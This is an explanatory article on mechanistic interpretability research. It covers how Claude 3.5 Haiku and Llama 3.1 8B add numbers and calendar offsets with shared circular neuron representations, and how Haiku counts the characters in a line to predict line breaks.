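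Haiku's explanation is wrong mainly about the carry and the tens column, since the model does look up the result of 6 and 9. The graph contains no carry, but it is incomplete, so the interventions are better evidence. In longhand, the tens digit depends on the result from the units column, but the features for a sum near 92 barely changed when the researchers suppressed the last digits. The altered answers, 98 and 91, don't settle the question, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 6 also produce a carry.

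The mismatch applies to sums that the model answers immediately. If the model first wrote out the column addition, later tokens could use that written work, and the explanation might then be accurate.

### What the graphs leave out

The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. In an attribution graph, the part it fails to reconstruct appears as error nodes, which influence later features but have no explained cause. For some prompts, these nodes leave almost nothing explained. For example, when a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

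Attribution graphs also don't explain why attention heads move particular information, because the researchers freeze the attention weights. The graphs only show what the heads moved. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Ameisen and colleagues' graph traced the answer to a feature that marked option B as correct, but didn't show how the model identified the right option. This probably matters less for "36+59=", since the heads only have to fetch two numbers from fixed places. It may matter more for the journal citation, where the model also has to find the right numbers to add. The similar graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still have the same limitation.

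The replacement model may also reach the same output by different means. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the smaller model and in its replacement, then compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. One known difference is that a single cross-layer feature can stand in for a chain of similar features in the real model. The steps in the graph for 36 + 59 therefore need not match the steps in Haiku one for one.

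Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those. Even in the published cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic says a person took several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

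## One addition mechanism for numbers, months, days and hours in Llama 3.1 8B

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same lookup feature for plain sums and for the publication years of journal volumes. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues reported a broader kind of reuse in Llama 3.1 8B. They could trace it to individual neurons because Meta has published the model's weights. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The Clock algorithm on a circle of months would instead go from August to February in one rotation, without producing a 14. Llama handles weekdays and 24-hour clock times the same way as months, using many of the neurons it uses for plain addition.

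### Errors past the end of the year

The researchers combined every month, weekday and hour with offsets of up to two full cycles, so the month prompts ran from one month after January to twenty-four months after December. For offsets of up to one cycle, Llama got 82 per cent of the month questions right, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. Accuracy depended heavily on the size of the ordinary sum, with January and Monday counting as 1 and midnight as 0:

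| Task | Sum within the first cycle | Within the second | Within the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

On a circle, adding four months is a third of a turn whether you start from January or November, so a model that added by rotating should do equally well on both. The decline on larger sums makes more sense if the model computes an ordinary sum and then has to bring it back within the cycle. This evidence isn't decisive, because the largest sums also come from long offsets such as "twenty months", which are presumably rare in the training text.

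Llama did worse when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24 than on calendar and clock questions over the same range of numbers. It therefore has no general method for modular arithmetic that would explain its success with months.

### Where the two inputs meet

Finding where the model adds requires changing the month without changing the offset, and vice versa. Patching the whole vector at the last token can't do this once that vector contains both inputs. The researchers therefore used distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to patch.

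The method starts with a simple causal model of the task, which here has three variables: the starting month, the offset and the answer. The researchers choose one variable, one layer and a number of directions $k$. They run the language model on an original prompt and on a second, counterfactual prompt, which give the vectors $\mathbf{h}_o$ and $\mathbf{h}_c$, and they replace the original vector with

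$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_o + \mathbf{R}\left(\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_c - \mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_o\right)$$

The columns of $\mathbf{R}$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors. The bracket is the difference between the two vectors along those $k$ directions, and the formula adds that difference to the original vector. The rest of the vector stays the same. Training adjusts $\mathbf{R}$, but not the language model, until the patched model gives the output that the causal model predicts.

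Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April, and the counterfactual asks for six months after October. If the patched directions contain the starting month, the model should answer December, two months after October. If they contain the offset, it should answer October, six months after April. If they contain the answer, it should give the counterfactual's answer, April. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the patched model gives the predicted output.

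For each task, the researchers trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512 others, all from prompts that Llama answers correctly. These are the test results on either side of the MLP in layer 18:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
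| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just after this MLP, the accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points. The researchers could therefore patch the two inputs separately only before the MLP; after it, they could patch the answer. They concluded that the MLP combines the inputs. In plain addition, the two numbers were already hard to separate before the MLP, so earlier layers may have begun combining them.

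The researchers next looked for the circle by fitting a circular probe to the top five principal components, following the method of Engels and colleagues. At the token for the starting day or month, they found a circle in many successive layers. At the last token, they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer could be patched there from layer 18 onward.

Failing to find a shape is weak evidence that it is absent, especially when the search covers only five components. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues saw the circle of answers only after subtracting everything they could predict from each input alone. The case against rotation in layer 18 therefore depends more on what the researchers found there instead.

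### Moving a sum from one task to another

If layer 18 produces a 14 for six months after August, that 14 should also work in a plain sum. To test this, the researchers combined the answer directions they had learned for addition with those for months, and patched between tasks along all of them.

The researchers ran the model on "6+8=" and patched the resulting activations into month prompts. The model should then answer February, the fourteenth month counting from January, whatever the prompt asked. At layer 18, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the unpatched model answers comparable questions correctly. The patched model answered with a month rather than the number 14.

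In the opposite direction, they patched from month prompts into plain sums. Patching from "six months after August" made the model output 14 (6 + 8), regardless of which two numbers it was asked to add. The patches produced the predicted sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never made a month more probable.

Two months after January and three months after December are both March, but their sums are 3 and 15. When the researchers patched prompts like these into addition, the model output different numbers. A circle of period 12 puts 3 and 15 at the same point, so it can't explain the difference. Distributed alignment search trains directions to have a chosen effect, so it might find some that the model doesn't normally use. That is less of a concern for this result because the researchers had trained the directions for each task separately,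 and never to carry a sum from one task to another.

The patches also showed why Llama gets many questions wrong. For example, twenty months after October has a sum of 30 and should give June, but Llama answers such prompts incorrectly. When the researchers patched from month prompts that Llama had got wrong, the model still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. It had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month. This fits the decline in accuracy for sums beyond the first cycle.

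Some answers were 100 too high, an effect the researchers call an echo. Patching from the prompt about six months after August raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds place in these tasks because the sums are always small. The circles they later found have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle. Something else must distinguish the two numbers in plain addition, and it is apparently missing from the month prompts.

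The weekday results are messier, as the researchers acknowledge. When they patched from weekday prompts into addition prompts, the sums came out 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5. In a later experiment, counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, gave the most consistent results. They suspect that the model has no standard numbering for weekdays, but they do not claim to understand these results.

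### Steering with probes trained on plain addition

The researchers then tested whether the sum in layer 18 has the periodic form that Kantamneni and Tegmark described as a helix. They trained probes on prompts such as "8+5=" to predict the sine and cosine of the sum for every period up to 150. The probes did well at periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When the researchers applied the same probes to months, weekdays and hours without further training, they again found circles with base-10 periods, even though these tasks have natural cycles of 12, 7 and 24.

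Since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, they also steered with these directions. To replace the sum with a chosen number $n'$, they moved the activation on the circle of each period $T$ to

$$\alpha\, r_T\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $r_T$ is the activation's original distance from the circle's centre and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Four months after March has a sum of 7, which gives July. Steering the sum to 6 should change the answer to June. For months and hours they moved five circles at once, for weekdays only those of period 2, 5 and 10, and for addition all six.

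Averaged over all prompts, the most probable answers followed the chosen number in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks share these directions, because the probes were never trained on months or weekdays. But the researchers had to set $\alpha$ to 10, which pushed the activations ten times as far from the centre as they normally are. Results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets on the prompt about seven months after January but largely failed on the one about three months after. Feucht and colleagues think the periodic features in layer 18 may not fully override what happens in later layers. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" because of the tenfold amplification.

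Yudin (2026) repeated the steering on the same model in *Algorithms in a real LLM*, a single-author work published on a personal website without peer review. With a steering factor of 10, the answer followed the target in 60 per cent of cases for addition, 55 per cent for weekdays and 65 per cent for months, all far above chance. A factor of 5 worked better on the calendar tasks, reaching 79 per cent for months. Steering five layers at once with a factor of 10 reduced success on months to zero, presumably because the activations became too unlike those the model normally produces.

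When Yudin also removed the twelve probe directions from layer 18, accuracy fell only from 69 to 67 per cent on weekdays and from 92 to 86 per cent on addition. In another of his experiments, removing twelve newly fitted directions from the same layer cut weekday accuracy to about 25 per cent. He doesn't explain the difference, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The small losses resemble those of Kumar and colleagues, who found that removing number shapes harmed Llama less than the other two models they studied. If Llama has other copies of the sum, this would help explain why steering one set of circles takes such a large push.

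### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs has a gate vector $\mathbf{g}$ and an up vector $\mathbf{u}$ for its two weighted sums, and a down vector $\mathbf{d}$ for the direction in which it writes. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream, the neuron adds

$$\text{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}$$

to the stream, where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

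The researchers looked for neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. They scored each one by how much of its down vector lies within the answer directions from distributed alignment search:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{R}^{\top}\mathbf{d}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the neuron writes only in those directions. A random vector would score about 0.06, because there are 16 directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions. The researchers set a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it for addition, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's neurons. The counts were 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All of these neurons were among the 28 for addition, except one for hours.

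They then set the activations of these neurons to zero. In a separate test, they kept the 28 and set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. The results for the calendar and clock tasks are for offsets of up to one cycle:

| Task | Unchanged model | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
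| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition by about 70 points, while removing the other 99.8 per cent of the layer's neurons lowered it by only about 8. Removing a random set of 28 would therefore hardly matter. Accuracy on every task stayed well above chance without the 28 neurons, so the model can get part of the answer elsewhere. The neurons also mattered when the questions were worded differently, including in ways that Llama handles badly. For example, it was right only 19 per cent of the time when asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

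Each neuron's activation rises and falls regularly as the sum increases. The neurons form groups with the same six periods as the probes, and each neuron writes mostly in the plane of the circle that matches its period. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so the model can add on one circle without disturbing the others. The neurons that the model doesn't need for months and weekdays have long periods, which makes sense because the sums in those tasks are small.

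### How the neurons add 18 and 4

One of the period-5 neurons shows how gating supplies the multiplication needed for addition on a circle. On hour prompts, its gate sum is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and its up sum is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as 6 and 11 do. The neuron multiplies the two sums, so its output depends on the combination of starting hour and offset.

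The products help because of another identity from trigonometry:

$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\cos(x+y)+\tfrac12\cos(x-y)$$

If the gate follows a wave in the first number and the up sum follows a wave in the second, their product contains a wave in the total. It also contains an unwanted wave in the difference, which other neurons with shifted waves could cancel. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected this kind of product in GPT-J but could not isolate it. Llama's neurons fit this description only approximately, because SiLU suppresses most of the negative half of the gate's wave. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the multiplication is beneficial. On hour prompts, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs between gate and up in this way. The others read both inputs with both vectors, as all 28 do in plain addition.

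For the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00, the positions on four of the circles are:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Total | Remainder of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, or 36° | 2 |

Several neurons together compute each row of this table. In the plane of a circle, each neuron contributes an arrow. The neuron's down vector fixes the line the arrow lies along, and the arrow's length depends on the neuron's activation. A negative activation reverses the arrow. For period 5, the arrows from six neurons add up to one pointing roughly towards 144 degrees. When the starting hour changes, the six lengths change and the combined arrow turns to the angle for the new remainder.

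These four circles don't determine the answer, because 2, 22, 42 and 62 have the same position on all of them. The neurons with periods 50 and 100 could separate these numbers but are almost inactive on this prompt, so some other part of the model must indicate that the sum is near 22 rather than 2. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, because in plain addition, keeping only the 28 neurons led to errors mostly when both numbers were large.

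The period-2 group has two neurons. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Within the answer directions, their down vectors are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. But the second neuron's activation is always negative, so the two write in opposite directions, one towards odd and the other towards even. When the researchers removed just these two neurons on the months task, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The circles with longer periods still indicated roughly where the answer was, but the model separated adjacent months less sharply.

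### Reconciling the sum with the month and weekday circles

Addition in base 10 is consistent with the earlier result of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answers by moving a day or month around its circle. They changed only the input, before the model had combined it with the offset. If the offset is six months, moving August to October would change the answer to April whether the model rotates by six months or adds 6 to 10 and converts 16 to April. The experiments at layer 18 can distinguish the two methods because they test the point where the inputs combine.

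The studies also used different models. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, while Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. The two Llama models are closely related, but with the prompts used in each study, Llama 3 8B was better at months than at weekdays, and Llama 3.1 8B was better at weekdays. Llama 3 8B also had a circle that repeats every six months, which fits the calendar but not base 10, although this circle may form only after the model computes the sum. Levy and Geva found circles for decimal digits in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, so either could have the representations needed for the same method, but this isn't evidence that they use those circles to add months.

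Once the circle of answers appears in Llama 3.1 8B, it affects the model's output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged the layer 28 activations for each day given as an answer and fitted a smooth, closed curve through the seven averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve. Between Monday and Thursday, the model's most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line between two days instead, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. They found the same contrast for months.

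The model has already done the addition by layer 28, so this steering tests how it reads out the answer. Even at an earlier layer, an orderly sequence of days wouldn't prove that the model adds by rotation, because each point on the steering curve lies near an average activation that already leads to a particular day, however the model stores that day. Yudin got a similar sequence from Monday to Friday in layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found no reliable weekday circle.

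### From 14 to February

The calendar circle appears at the month's token before the addition and again after it, with base-10 circles in between. Goodfire suggests that going through base 10 saves parameters, which are limited, because one addition mechanism can serve many tasks. The shared neurons are consistent with this, but nobody has trained a model with more or fewer parameters to see whether the sharing changes.

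We do not yet know how Llama turns 14 into February. The patches show that the layers after 18 make this conversion, and the errors show that it often fails for larger sums, but Feucht and colleagues did not trace the components responsible. The model might use a separate rule to map each possible sum to a month, since the 288 month prompts have only 35 possible sums. It might instead subtract 12 when the sum is too large, or translate the base-10 circles into a position on the circle of months.

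They also did not test questions that count backwards, such as which month comes four months before July, or questions about the distance between two months. A model could answer the first kind by adding a negative number with the same neurons, or by using a separate mechanism for subtraction.

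## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line

The prompts in the arithmetic problems contained the numbers, months or days to be combined, but sometimes a model needs a quantity that the prompt doesn't state. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width, and each line ends at the last word that fits. To predict where a line ends, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps this count, in work that Anthropic first published in October 2025.

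### Characters that the model cannot see

One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters. It stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", and the next word should be "aluminum". The current line has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the right prediction is a newline, the character that ends a line. In a second version, the element has atomic number 50 and the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

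Haiku receives only tokens, so it can't see that a line is nearly full the way a person can. The token for "called" doesn't show how many letters the word has, so the model has to learn the length of each token during training. It then has to add up the lengths since the last newline and compare the total with the line width, which it also has to infer. The first line of the prompt has 49 characters, and adding a space and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit must be between 49 and 52.

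Even small models learn to predict newlines in fixed-width text. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that sorted the skills of a 70-million-parameter model into clusters, and this skill was among the top 400.

To test Haiku, the researchers took varied prose, removed the newlines and rewrapped it at widths of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. The researchers also knew the true character count at every token from the wrapped text. They define this count as the number of characters since the last newline, including those in the current token.

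### Ten features and one curve

The researchers first tried probing and patching, but made little progress. They had been training probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of the count and the line width. They then used an attribution graph for the "aluminum" prompt to find dictionary features that respond to the position in the line. Two of these were active on "called", one that responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another that responds to roughly 45 to 65. The ranges are approximate, since the true count at "called" is 42, slightly below the second range.

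The researchers found the rest of the family by averaging the activation of each dictionary feature at every count. Ten features rose and fell smoothly as the count increased. Their ranges overlap, so two are active for most counts. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a particular location. The ranges also widen as the count increases, and biological perception of numbers similarly becomes coarser for larger numbers.

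Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges. This suggests that the number ten was not an accident of the dictionary's size, although a larger dictionary might have cut a continuous curve into ever narrower pieces. Some features did split in another way. Three covered counts of about 20 to 45, but one of them responded at every line width, one mainly on wide lines and one mainly near the end of a line.

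Features that fade in and out like this suggest an underlying continuous curve. To look for it, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, giving 150 vectors. Six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve similar to a helix along the first three components and a more complicated twist along the other three. When the researchers rebuilt the stream from the ten features alone, the result followed nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

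The curve describes averages, and individual tokens are scattered around it. When the researchers trained a classifier to choose among the 150 possible counts, its typical error after layer 1 was about five characters.

### Why a straight line would not be enough

A linear probe after layer 1 can predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 even though the count lies on a curve. The probe uses only a direction in which the activations move steadily as the count rises. It would do equally well if the count lay on a straight line, just as you can work out how many steps you have climbed from your height on either a spiral or a straight staircase.

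The high $R^2$ is also consistent with errors large enough to change whether a word fits on the line. If the counts ranged evenly from 1 to 150, an $R^2$ of 0.985 would correspond to a typical error of about five characters, while "aluminum" in the example exceeds the limit by only one.

Storing 150 counts on a straight line alone would be difficult because activations are noisy. Suppose two counts have to be at least one unit apart for the model to distinguish them reliably. If the counts start near zero, the vector for 150 would be about 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a large range causes problems in a transformer. Shortening the line would solve that problem, but neighbouring counts would then be too close together to distinguish reliably.

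Longer vectors wouldn't help much anyway, because the network rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. After that, the counts differ only in direction, and a straight line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, however long it is. Suppose, for example, that the stream contains only the count, that the vector for a count of 0 is 10 units long, and that each character adds one unit at right angles to it. The vectors for counts 1 and 2 then differ in direction by 5.6 degrees, but those for 149 and 150 differ by less than 0.03 degrees.

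A curve that bends through several dimensions avoids this because its points can be about equally far from the origin and still lie in clearly different directions. Haiku's curve ripples as it bends, which is nearly the best way to keep many points distinct in a few dimensions.

### Removing and replacing the count

To test whether Haiku depends on the curve, the researchers ablated the main directions it occupies at one early layer. For comparison, they ablated the same number of random directions instead. Removing the curve's directions made Haiku's predictions much worse when the next token was a newline, and had little effect otherwise.

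According to Gurnee and colleagues, these directions are less likely than most to carry other features, because the character count is active on nearly every token, which makes it harder for other features to share its directions.

They also replaced one count with another. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average vector for a chosen count $c$:

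$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c}$$

They did this in three adjacent early layers. They also kept the count at the preceding word, "also", six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. With its space and full stop, "aluminum." takes up ten characters, so it fits within the 50-character limit only if the count is 40 or less.

Changing the count within the six dimensions of the curve, while leaving the rest of the vector as it was, was enough to alter Haiku's decision about whether to break the line. This is stronger evidence than the ablation, which shows only that the model relies on those directions. Replacing the count changes the behaviour in a way that depends on the chosen number.

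### How attention heads add up token lengths

Haiku starts its count from the length of each token, which it stores in its token embeddings. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens of the same length, for lengths from 1 to 14 characters. These averages lay roughly around a circle, and they also rose and fell along a third direction.

Attention heads then combine the lengths of the tokens in the line. The heads affected the count about four times as much as the MLPs did, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis. They concentrated on the first two layers (layers 0 and 1).

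They describe a simple way in which a single head could count characters. The head starts with all its attention on the last newline, which contributes nothing to its output. Each later token in the line takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention and contributes a vector in one fixed direction $\mathbf{u}$, as long as the token's number of characters, $\ell_i$. After $j$ tokens, the output is

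$$\sum_{i=1}^{j}\alpha\,\ell_i\,\mathbf{u} = \alpha\,(\ell_1+\dots+\ell_j)\,\mathbf{u}$$

which is proportional to the character count. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, a line of 42 characters would give an output 2.1 units long. But the newline would have no attention left to give up after 20 tokens, so the head could not count any further. It would also put all the counts on a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku divides the counting among several heads, which shift their attention away from the newline at different points in the line. For the first few tokens after a newline, a head attends only to that newline. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, until the newline receives none. The newline's share of attention therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains, and the head multiplies this by an average token length of about four characters. The head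 also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

One head in layer 0 attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, writing towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must contain about eight tokens, so the head writes towards a count of 40. This default assumes about five characters per token, although the average is roughly four. In between, the output is a mixture of the two. Tokens with fewer than four characters shift the output towards counts of 10 to 35, and tokens with five or more shift it the other way.

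### One line, token by token

The last line of the "aluminum" prompt shows what these estimates amount to. Suppose that Haiku's tokenizer makes one token of each word and its preceding space, and a separate token of the comma:

| Token | Characters | Tokens so far | Four per token | True count | What this head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| element | 7 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 to 20 |
| with | 5 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 5 to 20 |
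| atomic | 7 | 3 | 12 | 19 | 5 to 20 |
| number | 7 | 4 | 16 | 26 | A mixture |
| 13 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 29 | A mixture |
| comma | 1 | 6 | 24 | 30 | A mixture |
| also | 5 | 7 | 28 | 35 | A mixture |
| called | 7 | 8 | 32 | 42 | About 40, shifted upward |

At "called", multiplying the number of tokens by four gives 32, which is 10 below the true count of 42. The eight tokens average 5.25 characters, 1.25 more than four, so an exact correction would add 8 × 1.25 = 10. The head makes a much rougher correction, shifting its output upward from 40 because six of the eight tokens have at least five characters. It can't determine the count to the exact character.

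If the line continued to 16 tokens, this head would still write a count of about 40, because it would already have moved all its attention away from the newline. Other heads shift their attention later in the line, so they can distinguish larger counts.

### From straight outputs to a curve

The output of each important head in layer 0 lies almost on a straight line. A head adds up weighted contents from other tokens, so it can't produce more curvature than those contents already have. The curve comes from adding the outputs of several heads.

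Suppose one head's output grows during the first eight tokens and then stays constant, while a second head's output grows only between the eighth token and the sixteenth, in a perpendicular direction. Their sum moves along the first direction, turns a corner and continues along the second. With more heads that switch gradually and at different points, the path becomes a smoother curve with several bends.

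The heads in layer 1 do much the same, but they can also take the first estimate of the count as input and make it more precise. Their outputs are already curved because their inputs are. To measure the precision, the researchers compared the summed outputs with a probe direction for each count and took the best match as the prediction. The five main heads in layer 0 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers raised this to 0.97.

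The evidence for what each head does comes from its weights, its attention patterns and its average output. The causal tests involve only the finished count, so they don't directly confirm each head's role. But the account explains why the count is approximate at first and improves from layer to layer.

### Looking for the curve in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so other researchers can't repeat these experiments on it. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the newline at the end of a line.

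GPT-2 models of all sizes got only 12 to 20 per cent correct. Pythia-410M, from another open family, reached 63.8 per cent, although it is much smaller than GPT-2 XL, which reached 19.7 per cent. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference, and T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more. Google's Gemma 2 models did best, at 71 to 78 per cent.

The researchers then fitted a linear probe for the count at each layer and ran PCA on the average activations at the best one:

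| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, the averages again form an orderly, helix-like curve. Three components are usually enough to contain it, whereas Haiku's curve needs six, and the layers where the count is easiest to read come later than in Haiku. The probe's $R^2$ is also a poor predictor of how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160M has a higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410M but predicts only 36.1 per cent of the newlines. The Gemma 3 models all predict at least 63.9 per cent, although the probe does badly on the one in the table.

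T-Tech also found dictionary features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B that respond to limited ranges of counts. In each model, the peaks of the twenty most position-sensitive features cover nearly the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of the features often failed to mention that they respond to counts. Anthropic's researchers similarly could not tell their own features apart until they tested them on text with known counts.

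In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. This match may be an artifact, because PCA tends to produce waves that span whatever range the data cover, and T-Tech used only one line width. When a later study of Llama 3.1 8B extended the counts to 300, the curve did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, so it doesn't seem to repeat as the circles in the number codes do.

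T-Tech didn't intervene on the activations, so its results show that the count is present in these models but not that they use it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later provided evidence in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that Llama does use it. They removed the three main directions of the curve at layer 5, and the average error in placing the newline on 150-character lines rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had no effect.

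Related geometry appears in a larger model that counts down to a goal. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on tasks such as writing a sentence of a fixed length that ends in a given word. The model compares its current position with the target length and estimates how much remains. The paper found that the model uses the same geometric pattern that an earlier model used on a different task. It also uses this mechanism in various other texts, including some where it has to infer the target length from context.

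### Training Llama towards an ideal helix

Todd and colleagues also asked whether a model would break lines better if its count followed a cleaner curve. They left the original weights of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights in its first six layers. The training never rewarded the model for predicting the right token. It only moved the average activation for each count $v$ towards a point on an ideal helix,

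$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi v}{155},\ \tfrac{v}{155}\right)$$

and reduced the scatter among tokens with the same count. The researchers used probes to choose the three directions in which the helix should lie. They trained on line widths of up to 150 and tested on widths of up to 300. As the error, they took the number of characters by which the model's first predicted newline missed the width, allowing for the length of the next word.

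The original model had an average error of 13.5 characters, partly because it sometimes broke a line 40 to 100 characters too early. Training towards the helix lowered the average to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct tokens, with the same additional weights and texts, lowered it to 4.6. The two methods differed mainly when the model had seen only a few lines. After five or more lines, their errors were within 0.4 characters of each other.

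This doesn't yet show that the helix itself is responsible, because any training that makes the count more accurate might help. The researchers therefore tried other targets:

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The correct count, according to a linear probe | 7.9 |
| Ideal circle, without the straight component | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
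| Llama's own curve, enlarged by a fifth | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| No additional training | 13.5 |

The helix did best, but the linear probe's target came close, so most of the improvement seems to come from a more accurate count and only a little from the shape.

The shape mattered more in the same researchers' experiment on months. They trained Llama to place the starting month and the offset on ideal circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20, the base-10 periods that Feucht and colleagues had found. On questions with sums of up to 96, this raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, about the same as ordinary training (71.9 per cent). Training with evenly spaced points on a line gave 60.5 per cent. These are the best results from many settings. When the researchers chose the settings by accuracy on a limited range of unseen sums, both the circles and ordinary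 training reached 62.8 per cent.

But cleaner shapes alone are not enough. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Copying the whole vector at layer 5 gave the full improvement, so most of the useful change must lie outside the three directions that the helix training targeted. Ordinary training supports this conclusion, since it reduced the error most but barely changed how well the activations fitted a helix ($R^2$ rose from 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 after training on the helix).

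Copying the improved circles also did almost nothing for calculations with months. The 16 directions that had changed most contained mainly the sum of the month and the offset, and copying them restored most of the improvement. Training the circles for the inputs had also given the model a clearer representation of the sum, in directions the researchers had not targeted.

Training towards the helix also lowered Llama's accuracy from 65.4 to 62.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 52.5 to 49.8 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ordinary training on line breaks left both scores almost unchanged, as did training on the month circles.

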